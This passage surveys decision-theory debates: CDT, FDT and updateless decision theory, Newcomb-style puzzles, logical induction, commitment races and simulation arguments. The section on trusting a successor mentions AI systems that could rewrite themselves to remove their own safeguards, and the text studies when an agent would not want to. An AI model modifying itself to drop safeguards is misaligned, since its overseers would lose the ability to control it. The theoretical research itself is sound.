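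The engineer could also change what a CDT agent cares about. In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma between twins, each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that twin goes free and the other serves ten. A CDT agent that minds its twin's sentence as much as its own counts two years for mutual silence and ten for every other combination, so silence is never worse than confessing and sometimes better. A proud blackmail victim who would rather bring the blackmailer down than submit has no reason to pay. Such agents would still take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises. One reader objected that changing what agents want leaves no fixed goal for comparing decision theories. The objection is fair if these agents are used to defend CDT, but an engineer could still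 build them.

### What the agent is supposed to suppose

Schwarz's other main objection is that an FDT agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. If it reasoned from that falsehood as mathematicians do, it could derive anything. For example, falsely supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars and a round square. An agent that stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic while denying something they entail also has incoherent probabilities. It is also unclear how much else the supposition changes. If supposing a different output in one problem changes the output in another, the agent might choose an act in the first problem because of what a different act would achieve in the second.

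Yudkowsky and Soares had called this the main drawback of FDT and argued that it is a technical difficulty, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody knows whether that conjecture is false, whereas an FDT agent may be almost certain what its function returns.

The moral philosopher William MacAskill raised a related objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and vice versa. The two machines compute the same function if the sign's meaning is reversed there, but different functions if it means what it does here. MacAskill concludes that no fact settles whether a predictor is running your algorithm, so FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation. Abram Demski, a researcher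 who replied under the post, agreed that this was a serious challenge, but he thought that anyone who explains minds as computations already needs facts about which computation a physical system carries out.

Schwarz's consistent alternative, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", resembles an idea that Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected, in which the agent imagines that it used a different decision function. They objected that the predictor examined the real function, so the agent would still have to imagine the forecast changing to match. This objection seems weaker against Schwarz, because if the predictor examined this very agent, and the agent had been of a different kind all along, the forecast would have been different too. But his supposition is only about the agent itself, so it need not change what the agent's twin does.

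### Procreation

Schwarz's best-known counterexample relies on that difference. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make him miserable, but he would much rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have a child. A CDT agent in his place stays childless and has a much better life.

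We can put illustrative numbers on this. Suppose he values a childless life at 100, a miserable one at 20 and never existing at 0. Let q be the prior probability that his father's choice was the output of the same function on the same input, and suppose that otherwise his father would have had him anyway. The two outputs are worth:

Procreate: 20

Stay childless: (1 − q) × 100 + q × 0

Procreating is better if q is more than 0.8.

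This result depends on both halves of the theory. If the man takes his own existence as given, he does best to stay childless. He also stays childless if he considers only what his policy causes, as in the updateless CDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe, because a son's policy does not cause his father's. Schwarz's narrower supposition gives the same answer because it concerns only the son.

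Readers of the review doubted that father and son could be in the same position. One pointed out that the father's existence did not depend on his choice in the way the son's does. If the father had no reason to think that *his* father had faced the question, he received a different input from his son, and under FDT he should have avoided the misery. We then can't infer whether the son was born from what the son's function returns for the son's input. Another reader traced the argument back through the generations and concluded that there must have been a first person, who had no such reason to procreate.

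Schwarz answered that he had said only that the man has *reason to believe* his father faced the same choice. This saves the example, because the father received the same relevant input if he held the same belief about his own father, whether or not it was true. Even the first man in the line could have held this belief by mistake and made himself miserable to ensure that he existed, although his existence was never in danger.

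The case also depends on how the agent values worlds in which nobody ever runs its algorithm. UDT needs a utility for every possible history, including these, but it doesn't say what the utility should be. If never existing is worth v, procreating is better when

q > 80 / (100 − v)

At v = 0 the threshold is 0.8, and at v = −300 it falls to 0.2. At v = 20 it reaches 1, so a man who thinks a miserable life is no better than never having lived has no reason to procreate. If n successive generations of men receive the same input, the choice also depends on whose lives count. A policy of procreating gives n lives worth 20 each, while childlessness gives one life worth 100. Someone who cares about the total value of these lives prefers procreation when n is more than five, while someone who cares about the average prefers childlessness.

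Another commenter argued that Procreation compares the two theories unfairly, because the FDT agent chooses between a bad life and no life, while the CDT agent chooses between a bad life and a good one. This describes their options as they look before either man is born. A causal theorist can answer that both men are already alive, and that the FDT agent treats his existence as still at stake only because he follows FDT.

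Parfit's hitchhiker may also owe his life to his policy, but he already exists when the driver judges him, and at that moment he wants to be someone who pays. The son did not exist when his father made his choice. The usual argument is that an agent should act as its earlier self would have committed to act, but the son had no earlier self at that point, so he has to use a prior he never held. He could exclude from that prior every world in which he doesn't exist. But this amounts to updating on the observation that he exists, and he would have to explain why he updates on that observation and not on others.

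### Bomb

MacAskill's main counterexample concerns an agent who certainly exists and knows what each option will bring. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent. She put the bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and left the box empty if it took Left. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so the choice cannot serve as a signal or a precedent. CDT and EDT take Right. According to MacAskill, FDT takes Left.

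One commenter noticed an ambiguity in the case: it doesn't specify what the simulation saw. Let ε be the error rate, 10⁻²⁴, and let D be the loss from burning to death, in dollars. The average losses are:

| Output with a bomb in Left | Output with Left empty | Loss if the simulation saw a bomb | Loss if the simulation saw Left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | εD | εD |
| Right | Left | just under $100 | $100 × ε |
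| Left | Right | just under $100, plus εD | nearly D |
| Right | Right | $100 | $100 |

If the simulation saw an empty box, the second policy is best, provided that burning is worse than losing $100, so an updateless agent who sees the bomb takes Right. The objection therefore applies only if the simulation saw a bomb. In that case, the first policy beats the second as long as D, the dollar loss the agent assigns to its death, is less than about $10²⁶. If D is $10 million, a policy of taking Left costs the agent 10⁻¹⁷ dollars on average, and a policy of taking Right costs it almost exactly $100.

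MacAskill objects that this average no longer matters to someone looking at the bomb. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows for certain what each option will bring them should choose the one that brings the most. An agent who takes Left saves $100 but is certain to burn to death. MacAskill considers the recommendation to take Left far less plausible than even the worst advice of CDT or EDT.

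Demski replied that an agent with a policy of taking Left will almost never meet the bomb, and that the story stipulates that the one-in-a-trillion-trillion error has happened. He compared the objection to the complaint of a gambler who accepts a bet at very favourable odds, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. In his view, anyone who poses a decision problem should also specify how agents come to be in it, and we should score the agents over that whole process. The error rate is part of MacAskill's description, so Demski thinks he may use it.

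The gambler comparison overlooks an important difference, which is that the gambler has already lost and has nothing left to decide, while the agent in Bomb can still walk away for $100. Demski could respond that an agent disposed to walk away never had the favourable bet, because the predictor would almost certainly have planted a bomb for it. This is true and explains why the disposition is costly, but the agent facing the bomb would still get nothing in return for burning.

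Doubts about the predictor also affect which policy is best. Suppose there is a prior probability d that someone plants the bomb whatever the agent's policy is. A policy of taking Left then loses about d × D, compared with about $100 for a policy of taking Right. With D at $10 million, Left is the better policy only if d is below 1 in 100,000. Almost nobody could be that confident about a dead stranger's methods, so a real updateless agent should probably take Right. The same applies to Schwarz's blackmailer. If ruin costs $100,000, an FDT agent pays the $1 unless mistaken or indiscriminate threats reach refusers less than once in 100,000 times. Schwarz accepted this but replied that the blackmailer could be more reliable than that. The two sides therefore disagree only when the predictor's reliability is far beyond anything people have experienced, and intuitions about such cases deserve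 some caution.

Defenders of Left must accept that an agent can be rational to burn to death when it knows that this will benefit nobody. Defenders of Right must accept that people who choose as they do nearly always lose $100, while those who would take Left nearly always lose nothing. As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay to bind itself before the forecast. Here it would pay almost $100 to commit to Left, but would want to escape the commitment as soon as it saw the bomb.

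One commenter who generally favoured UDT also conceded that taking Right could be rational for people who care only about themselves, wherever they find themselves. UDT ranks whole histories of the world, and its utility function cannot mark one person in a history as "me", so UDT may be unable to represent these people's preferences. The commenter thought that people plausibly do have such preferences.

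### The best policy and the rational act

MacAskill distinguishes a *criterion of rightness*, a standard for judging acts, from a *decision procedure*, a method for choosing them. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but players need rules of thumb, such as not bringing out the queen too early. CDT and EDT are criteria for acts. MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares argue mostly about procedures, as when they write that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. Even if they are right about the daughter, it doesn't follow that each of her acts is rational. Which procedure is best also depends on the surroundings, since a parent would hope for a different theory in a world that burned followers of FDT at the stake.

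He proposes applying CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else we might want to evaluate, which extends the causal theorist's defence of cultivating a disposition to one-box. In Bomb, this approach would recommend becoming someone who takes Left, if one could do so before the forecast, and taking Right on seeing the bomb. These recommendations are consistent because the first concerns which character to have and the second concerns which act to perform.

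Demski rejects the separation, holding that the best procedure should follow the best policies and that these should consist of the best acts. If CDT agents could choose a procedure for later problems, they would often choose FDT over their own theory, whereas FDT agents would keep theirs. He also refines the claim that such agents "get the most utility", saying that a UDT agent does best *by the prior that defines the problem*. MacAskill objected that, by this standard, someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found that she prefers hummus would have to order avocado. But the prior allows for either discovery, and the best policy under it is to order whichever sandwich she turns out to like.

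We can state the remaining dispute in game-theoretic terms by drawing a decision problem as a tree that branches with each chance event and each choice. UDT picks the plan with the highest expected utility from the root of the tree. CDT also requires the rest of the plan to be best from every point at which the agent has to choose. Both sides can agree that taking Left belongs to the best plan from the root, and that taking Right is best from the point where the agent sees the bomb. Concluding that taking Left is rational requires the further principle that an act is rational because it belongs to the best plan. Defenders of Guaranteed Payoffs reject this principle wherever the best plan conflicts with the best act at the point of choice. Comparing winnings cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which winnings to compare.

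The answer can also depend on whether the question is which theory would be ideal to program into an AI or what ideal rationality requires, two questions that Barnett separates. A programmer could reasonably dismiss Bomb on the grounds that the machine will never face it, but a theory of ideal rationality must still cover the case in which the bomb is there.

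## 2016 to 2025: being updateless about mathematical facts

### A coin made of arithmetic

In counterfactual mugging, everyone agrees that the coin had an even chance of landing heads. Suppose Omega instead uses a digit of pi so distant that nobody has calculated it. If the digit is even, Omega asks you for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid had it been even. When you hear the rules, you have no idea whether the digit is even or odd. By the time Omega asks for the money, your computer has calculated that it is even.

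Before the calculation, a policy of paying appeared to be worth $4,950 on average, the same as with a coin. But here the probability of one half expresses *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about a fact that already follows from what you know. An agent with unlimited computing power would never have been unsure about the digit, though it might still be unsure how a coin had landed. The probability therefore depends on how much thinking the agent has done, and there is no obvious point in that thinking from which to judge a policy.

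UDT1.1 also has a more immediate difficulty. In Dai's program for counterfactual mugging, the result of the toss was an argument of the world program, so the agent could consider both heads and tails, but a digit of pi is the same in every run. To compare policies, the agent has to work out what the world program does, which may involve calculating the digit. If the agent calculates it, it finds that paying costs $100 and brings nothing, so it refuses. Keeping the digit out of the agent's input doesn't help, because the agent can still calculate it while searching for the best policy.

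It is also less clear that the agent ought to pay. In one example, one AI wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and a distant digit of pi determines which of them controls the universe. The winner can keep control and get 10¹⁰ of what it wants, or hand control to the loser, which then gets 10²⁰ of what the loser wants. Before calculating the digit, each AI expects ½ × 10²⁰ if both have a policy of handing over control and ½ × 10¹⁰ if both have a policy of keeping it. Once the winner knows it has won, it gains nothing by handing over control.

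Some LessWrong users would keep control. They argue that both AIs can calculate the digit, so any plan the two share can use it, and that no consistent world has a different digit. Others answer that about half of all such digits are odd, so agents that hand over control do better across many problems of this kind. That defends a rule for many digits, but these agents face only one. A better argument is that either AI would rewrite itself to hand over control if it had the chance before calculating the digit. An agent that would accept the rewrite and later regret it has the same conflict with its later self as a CDT agent that binds itself before Newcomb's predictor arrives.

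### Prices for unproved sentences

To act on its earlier uncertainty, an agent needs sensible probabilities for mathematical sentences it cannot yet prove or refute. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors proposed *logical induction* as a way to produce them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) introduces it through the traditional betting argument for the laws of probability: anyone who breaks those laws will accept some set of bets that is certain to lose. The argument assumes a bookmaker who knows every logical consequence of your beliefs. Such a bookmaker also knows the digit, and can take your money however reasonable your estimate was. Logical induction requires only that nobody can do this with a simple program and limited computing power.

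A logical inductor works like a betting market. Each sentence has a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The traders are programs with limited running time, and a theorem prover proves more sentences at each stage. The prices at each stage serve as the agent's probabilities. The inductor sets them so that no trader can make unlimited money while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the market charged 70 cents for a ticket on "this digit is even" for one distant digit after another. A trader could sell every ticket and make an average of 20 cents on each without calculating any digits. The inductor has to remove this opportunity, so the price moves towards 50 cents. Once the prover reaches a digit, the price of its ticket goes to $1 or $0. These guarantees concern the long run, and the earliest prices can be almost anything.

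### Choosing early how to use later knowledge

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes an agent that uses the same inductor at two different stages. If the agent has time to run it for n stages, it proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the inductor to a much earlier stage, f(n). Demski's example is f(n) = log n, so with logarithms to base 2 and n equal to a million, the first part lasts about 20 stages.
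2. It uses the prices at that stage to pick the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy is now a program that takes all the prices at stage n as its input and returns an action.
3. It runs the inductor to stage n, gives the prices to the chosen policy, and does what the policy returns.

The number n also labels the problem the agent is facing, one of a series that grows larger as n does. The agent cares only about the payoff in problem n. But at the early stage, n can be too large a number for the market to have prices for sentences that mention it. With m for the early stage f(n), the agent therefore picks the policy p that maximises

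E_m( U(x) | f(x) = m and the policy in problem x is p )

Here x is an unspecified problem with the same early stage, U(x) is the payoff in that problem, and E_m is the expectation according to the prices at stage m.

Now and then the agent picks a policy at random, at times that the early market cannot predict. This *exploration* gives the market evidence about policies that the agent would otherwise never use. It solves the problem of the $5 and the $10, because an agent that occasionally takes the $10 and sees what happens cannot keep believing that the $10 would bring it nothing.

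In the pi version of counterfactual mugging, the early market cannot calculate the digit, so it prices "even" at about 50 cents, and the agent selects a policy of paying. The later market finds that the digit is even, and the agent follows the policy and pays. It can still use its knowledge of the digit elsewhere. If someone also offers an even-money bet on the digit, the best policy is to bet on whichever parity has the higher price in the later market. When a reader suggested ignoring the coin, Demski replied that information doesn't divide neatly into what an agent should use and what it should ignore. A policy can specify how to respond to each piece of information.

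The agent also succeeds in the "agent simulates predictor" problem, in which an agent with more computing power than its predictor had calculated the forecast and then taken both boxes. Suppose the predictor can run the inductor to some stage between f(n) and n. It fills the big box if the price of "the agent takes one box" is at least 95 cents. The agent selects its policy too early to know the forecast, but it can tell that the forecast will depend on the policy, because the predictor has enough time to repeat the selection and respond to the result. The best policy is to take one box just over 95% of the time, which is worth about $1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to the price, the agent does best to take one box every time.

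Demski applies the same method to a case in which an agent's existence depends on what it would do. Someone designs an agent to plant flowers but gives it an arbitrary utility function, under which planting is bad. The creator examines the code first and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. For the agent, planting is less bad than never having existed. It will plant the flowers if it selects its policy before it can tell whether it exists, and if its utility function assigns a value to worlds where the creator never runs it. If the agent has axioms about itself or its sensory data from the start, as may seem natural, it could infer that it exists before selecting a policy. It would then have no reason to plant, just as the agent in Schwarz's Procreation case loses its reason to have a child.

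### How long to think before choosing

All these results require a suitable f. If the first part lasts too long, the early market can already calculate the digit or the forecast, and the agent refuses Omega or takes both boxes. If it is too short, the agent picks its policy using prices that may be nonsense. Suppose the early price of "7 × 8 = 54" is 2 cents. Omega asks the agent for $100 and explains that it would have given the agent $10,000 if 7 × 8 had been 54 and the agent were the sort to pay. A policy of paying then seems to be worth 0.02 × $10,000 − 0.98 × $100 = $102, so the agent pays. It would also pay at any other price above about one cent.

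Demski accepts that the choice of f involves a trade-off. If f grows more slowly, the agent can be updateless about easier calculations, but it takes longer to reach sensible policies and has to take stranger possibilities seriously. Because the method gives no guidance on choosing f, Demski calls it "just a dirty trick", though he knew of no other that solved as many problems at once.

Richard Ngo later suggested adding another stage, in which a still earlier market determines how to use the early market's prices. Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much but also give more influence to a market with very little information. In his view, "too early" means not having updated on enough and "too late" means having updated on too much, so no general formula can find the right point in between. Demski would rather look to human intuitions about what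 to be updateless about. An AI that updates on too little could hand control to beings we don't think exist, while one that updates on too much could miss chances to cooperate with distant agents that reason as it does.

For every f that keeps growing, the method seems to fail on a puzzle called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put. If the agent crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent ought to cross whenever it isn't exploring. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".

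1. Suppose the early market has a proof of C. The agent then selects a policy of staying put, so it crosses only if it is exploring.
2. If it crosses, the troll therefore blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. C is true.
3. The agent can follow this argument, so it can prove that if C is provable, C is true. By Löb's theorem, C is then provable.
4. Once the early market finds the proof, the agent stays off the bridge except when exploring.

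As in the $5 and $10 problem, the agent's refusal makes the harmful statement true. Exploration was the remedy for that problem, but it brings the troll out in this one. Demski had not checked this proof in detail. Another researcher, Paul Christiano, doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth wanted the agent to cross. Demski answered that such a trader would lose its money immediately if prices jump to $1 as soon as the prover proves a sentence, though he agreed that the point needed checking.

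The two-stage agent also offers a substitute for logical counterfactuals, the missing account of what would be true if an algorithm returned something else. At the early stage, the agent does not yet know which policy it will follow, so it can use ordinary conditional probabilities to work out what to expect given each policy. The answers depend on how early it does this. Demski thinks no stage gives the uniquely correct answers, although some give answers close to what people mean when they ask what would have happened.

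### Handing the choice to a successor

An agent that chooses a policy early resembles one that rewrites itself while it still knows little. Researchers use "Son of X" for the agent that a follower of decision theory X would turn itself into if it could. For instance, Son of CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examines it after the rewrite.

Choosing a policy for mathematical results amounts to choosing the program that a successor with more computing power will run. The policy assigns an output to each way the calculations might turn out, and a single program can do the calculations and return the corresponding output. If an agent gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself, its successor will therefore be updateless about whatever it calculates after the rewrite. Demski sees a difference in practice, because the policies that solve these puzzles are simple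 programs that leave most of the reasoning to the later market.

Son of X is hard to study because one has to predict how X would rewrite itself before one can predict what the successor would choose. Some readers saw no problem in that, arguing that if we trust X to make decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we are in trouble anyway. This may satisfy someone building an agent, but, as *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out, it gives no reason to pay to an agent that meets Omega before it has had a chance to rewrite itself. The same essay shows that the successor's behaviour depends on X. Suppose Omega makes its prediction before the rewrite and asks for money afterwards. Son of CDT refuses, because the rewrite cannot have caused the prediction, while Son of EDT may pay, because the rewrite was evidence of what Omega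 had predicted. The successor also uses the logical probabilities that X had at the time of the rewrite, so one again has to decide how long X should think beforehand.

Dai proposed a two-stage agent called UDT2 in 2011. He saw that the length of the first stage becomes harder to choose when there are several such agents. Each builder has a reason to make their agent's first stage shorter than would otherwise be best, so that it commits before the others.

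### Racing to commit

In Slepnev's bargaining game over $10, the human who wrote 9 did well because the agent foresaw it and had to write 1. If two powerful agents play and one commits to 9 after very little thought, the other can calculate this and do no better than write 1. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it finds out what the other has done. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called this a *commitment race*.

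Suppose each agent's early market assigns probability q to the other agent giving way to a demand for $9, and probability 1 to a demand for $5 succeeding. Demanding $9 then has an expected value of $9q, which is more than $5 if q is above 5/9. If both agents start with q = 0.6, both demand $9 and get nothing. Either agent could have discovered the other's demand by thinking longer, but would then have been the one to give way.

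In a commitment race, the agent that commits after less calculation counts as "earlier", regardless of clock time, because the other agent can then include that commitment in its own reasoning. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists the extension of commitment races into this "logical time" among the theory's open problems, along with the difficulty of making the most obvious form of logical updatelessness work.

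Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that the difficulty is general. An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can respond better to the situation, but others may exploit this by arranging what it will learn. Ignoring the information prevents that kind of exploitation but risks a harmful conflict with an opponent who also ignores it. Which policy is better depends on the agent's prior, and the agent has to choose before it has learned enough to check that prior. Agents with different priors may choose incompatible policies.

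Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that Soto had made updateless agents sound afraid of information. He wrote that such an agent can learn anything, because it responds to each discovery as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed and admitted that he had caricatured these agents in places. But a past self may have wanted the agent to ignore a discovery because of what it expected other agents to do, and it can be wrong about them.

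Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem. Becoming more intelligent makes it easier to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of yourself, because the copy improves too. Smarter agents may find better ways to guarantee a fair deal, but also better ways to cheat on one. Soto's argument leaves open which ability will grow faster, so it is a reason to doubt that very intelligent agents will necessarily cooperate, not evidence that they won't.

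One reader of Soto's essay proposed that agents should be updateless about observations but update on everything they calculate. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, so the race to commit ends, and it can still pay in counterfactual mugging with an ordinary coin. But it refuses to pay in the pi version, and in the agent-simulates-predictor problem it calculates the forecast and takes both boxes. The reader considered these losses acceptable, since logical muggings are probably rare and the agent could sometimes bind itself by other means, such as building another agent. Soto replied that the line between calculating and observing may not be sharp, and that agents that stay updateless about calculations might exploit those that don't. The first objection seems weaker because, as the reader noted, one can define an agent that has a fixed prior over worlds and updates only on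 its own internal calculations. The second is more serious, because whether the rule works depends on how many other agents adopt it.

Dai raises a related worry about mixed populations. Suppose that 90% of agents follow UDT and 10% follow CDT, and nobody can tell which is which. Random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the UDT agents all cooperate, they average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, more than the 1 they would get if they all defected. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. A CDT agent in this population would not want to become a UDT agent, which weakens the claim that UDT is simply an improvement on CDT.

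One commenter answered that you always benefit when others wrongly believe you are like them, just as you benefit from cheating when you know you will get away with it. Another added that no theory can do better than every opponent. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Any sensible driver swerves for a rock, so the rock always wins. For a theory to do as well against itself as the rock does against it, both drivers would have to win, which is impossible. Dai replied that a rock isn't a decision theory, whereas CDT is one that people defend. He was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. It had at first seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew how long the remaining ones would stay open.

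### Situations missing from the plan

The cases so far assume that the agent knows in advance what it might learn. UDT1.1 needs a complete list of possible inputs, but real agents run into situations they could not have described beforehand. A policy can include a general instruction such as "if something unexpected happens, think again", but the agent then does its thinking after the surprise, and has to decide what it would have wanted before it had the relevant concepts. One proposal, open-minded updatelessness, lets an agent revise its plan in light of possibilities it had never considered. A commenter on Soto's essay defended this as a standard of rationality, arguing that an agent with a specific reason to think revising would be harmful, for example because others would punish it, can conclude by the same standard that it should not revise. Without such a reason, the commenter argued,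 it would be arbitrary to assume that revising does harm.

Even with a complete list of inputs, the agent would face a long search, and it might also be unable to learn which policies are good if its environment can respond to the whole policy. For any policy, there is an environment that gives a high reward if the agent follows that policy in every conceivable situation and a low reward if it departs from it anywhere. An agent that might be in any of these environments cannot find a good policy by trial and error, because an almost correct policy gets no more reward than a completely wrong one. Dai and others can calculate the best policy in a puzzle because the puzzle's description specifies how the predictor responds. An agent without that description would have to learn how well others can predict it and which commitments are rewarded, and it can only hope to do so if its environment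 belongs to a much more restricted class.

A natural restriction is to consider only environments where an agent can find the best policy by choosing one output at a time, as UDT1 does. This excludes problems like the one with the numbered copies.

### When an agent would leave its successor alone

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that chooses in this way would not want to rewrite itself. They are interested in AI systems that could remove their own safeguards, but the mathematics applies to any agent. They say that an agent at one moment *trusts* an agent at another moment if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. The second agent is typically the first agent's later self.

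If the problem is fair, UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, and the proof is almost immediate. Any policy that includes rewriting has an *effective policy*, which produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. In a fair problem, two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility, so a policy with rewriting is never better than its counterpart without it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and has no later choices to trust. A realistic agent can't foresee exactly what its successor will do, and has to trust it for more general reasons.

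They therefore turn to UDT1, which can have good reason to rewrite itself when its outputs need coordinating. In their example, an agent presses a red or a green button twice, knowing which try it is on but not what it pressed before. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. Like the copies in the two rooms, it may press red because it expects to press red on the other try. On the first try, it would do better to press green and rewrite itself to press green again. To rule this out, Demski and colleagues assume that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent rates each of that policy's outputs at least as highly as the output it would actually give. It follows that UDT1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself in a fair problem. But they concede that this result depends mostly on the assumption, which amounts to the agent believing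 without justification that its decisions are good.

Their third theorem comes closer to what they want. The agent knows that its later outputs will be whatever UDT1 selects, but not what they will be. Each rewrite can change only one output and cannot force any further rewriting. For example, a robot might be able to solder its circuits to fix its response to some other input. In a fair problem, soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder and then giving that response anyway, which is worth no more than pretending to solder and then giving the best response. So if the robot expects UDT1 to select a response that good, it gains nothing by soldering.

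The last step requires the robot to value "whatever I will select" at least as highly as the best option, even though it doesn't know which option that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The theorem also assumes that the robot's outputs don't need to be coordinated in ways that UDT1 would miss, and that the robot can form expectations about its own expectations. An agent with limited computing power isn't guaranteed to meet any of these conditions.

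Such an agent would also have to deal with how poor its earliest beliefs are. Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to show how updateless reasoning could overcome a bad prior. Omega tosses a coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it pays you $100 if you would have paid on heads. The coin is biased, every bias is equally likely, and Omega first shows you ten practice tosses. If all ten land heads, the probability of another head is 11/12.

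If Omega bases its decision on what you would do after seeing those ten heads, paying is worthwhile only when the probability of heads is below 10/11. You should refuse, as someone who had updated would. But Omega might pay with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying across all the practice tosses you could have seen. You should then pay even after ten heads, because being willing to do so also raises your chance of a reward after every other sequence. With the same prior and the same rule, an agent therefore uses the evidence in one case and disregards it in the other, depending on what Omega takes into account. Such an agent could start from poor beliefs about arithmetic and still act on better ones later, except where it had a definite reason not to.

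Nobody has yet shown how to build a logical inductor that reasons this way. When an agent thinks, it "observes" the whole list of its new probabilities, so a policy has to assign an action to every such list. This is one obstacle, because a sentence describing one of these lists is far longer than any sentence the market has priced at that stage. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for extending the market's prices to longer sentences, so that each later stage looks like an ordinary update on an observation. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with further conditions of this kind, UDT1 could work for an agent that is uncertain about its own calculations.

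## Reasoning that you may be the simulation, from 2005 to 2026

The theories described so far get an agent to take one box, or to pay Omega, by changing how it evaluates its options. An agent that keeps CDT and updates on everything it observes can also make many of these choices if it accepts that it may be a simulation. A predictor that simulates the agent runs its algorithm on the same input that the real agent will receive, so the agent can't tell from its input whether it is real or simulated. A *self-locating belief* is a belief about which run, copy or moment one is, rather than about what the world is like.

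Neal credits his own earlier paper (2006) and Scott Aaronson (2005) with versions of this argument. David Lewis came close to it in 1979, when he wrote that the best way to predict his choice would be to put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament and watch what it did. As Neal remarks, Lewis did not seem to notice that he might then be the replica.

### A causal argument for one box

In Neal's 2026 version, the predictor measures your brain and body in great detail, simulates your deliberation at high speed, and fills the boxes before the real you begins to deliberate. Neal assumes that the simulation is conscious and that its thoughts are indistinguishable from yours. While you deliberate, you therefore give probability one half to being the simulation. He also assumes that you want the real person to get the money, whichever of the two you are. The real person's payoffs are:

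| | You are real; simulation takes one box | You are real; simulation takes both | You are simulated; real person takes one box | You are simulated; real person takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

If you are real, taking one box costs $1,000. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real box. By CDT, the expected gain from taking one box is

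½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

This is the same for any accuracy R, because neither gain depends on what the other run does. EDT also treats your choice as evidence about the other run, which makes the same choice with probability R. Neal calculates the gain under EDT as $999,000 × R.

When R is close to 1, EDT's figure is about twice CDT's. There are two runs, and CDT's figure includes only what this run causes. If both runs take one box instead of two, the real person receives $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, a gain of $999,000, or 2 × $499,500. EDT's figure includes the whole gain in either run, because one run's choice is evidence that the other makes the same choice. At R = ½ the choice is no evidence about the other run, and EDT's figure equals CDT's, $499,500.

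This reasoning differs from that of functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent treats its one output as settling both the prediction and the real choice. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, points out that an agent that follows the simulation argument can influence only one of the two.

The argument carries over to counterfactual mugging. Suppose that whenever the coin falls heads, Omega finds out what you would have done by simulating its request for $100. The earlier objection to paying, that you know the coin fell tails, then no longer applies, because you may be the real person on tails or the simulation on heads, with probability one half each. The expected gain from paying is ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, the same value that an updateless agent calculates using the probabilities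 from before the toss.

Neal doesn't suggest that anyone could build such a predictor. Present technology is nowhere near it, quantum physics rules out an exact copy of a person's physical state, and nobody knows whether a coarser copy would be good enough. But he thinks only simulation could predict people almost perfectly, because a choice may depend on whether a certain memory happens to surface or a pencil lead breaks during a calculation. He concedes that one could refuse to count this case as Newcomb's problem, since people in Newcomb's problem should know that the boxes are already filled, and someone who may be the simulation doesn't know this. But then, he says, Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible.

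### Two boxes when the forecast is statistical

Neal takes both boxes if the predictor doesn't use a simulation. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in what they eat, which church they attend and which books they have read. A predictor with some of this information forecasts their choices with 80% accuracy. If you live there and are about to take both boxes, you should expect the opaque one to be empty. You have little idea why, since the link might involve *The Divine Comedy*, arguments about predestination, or bowling.

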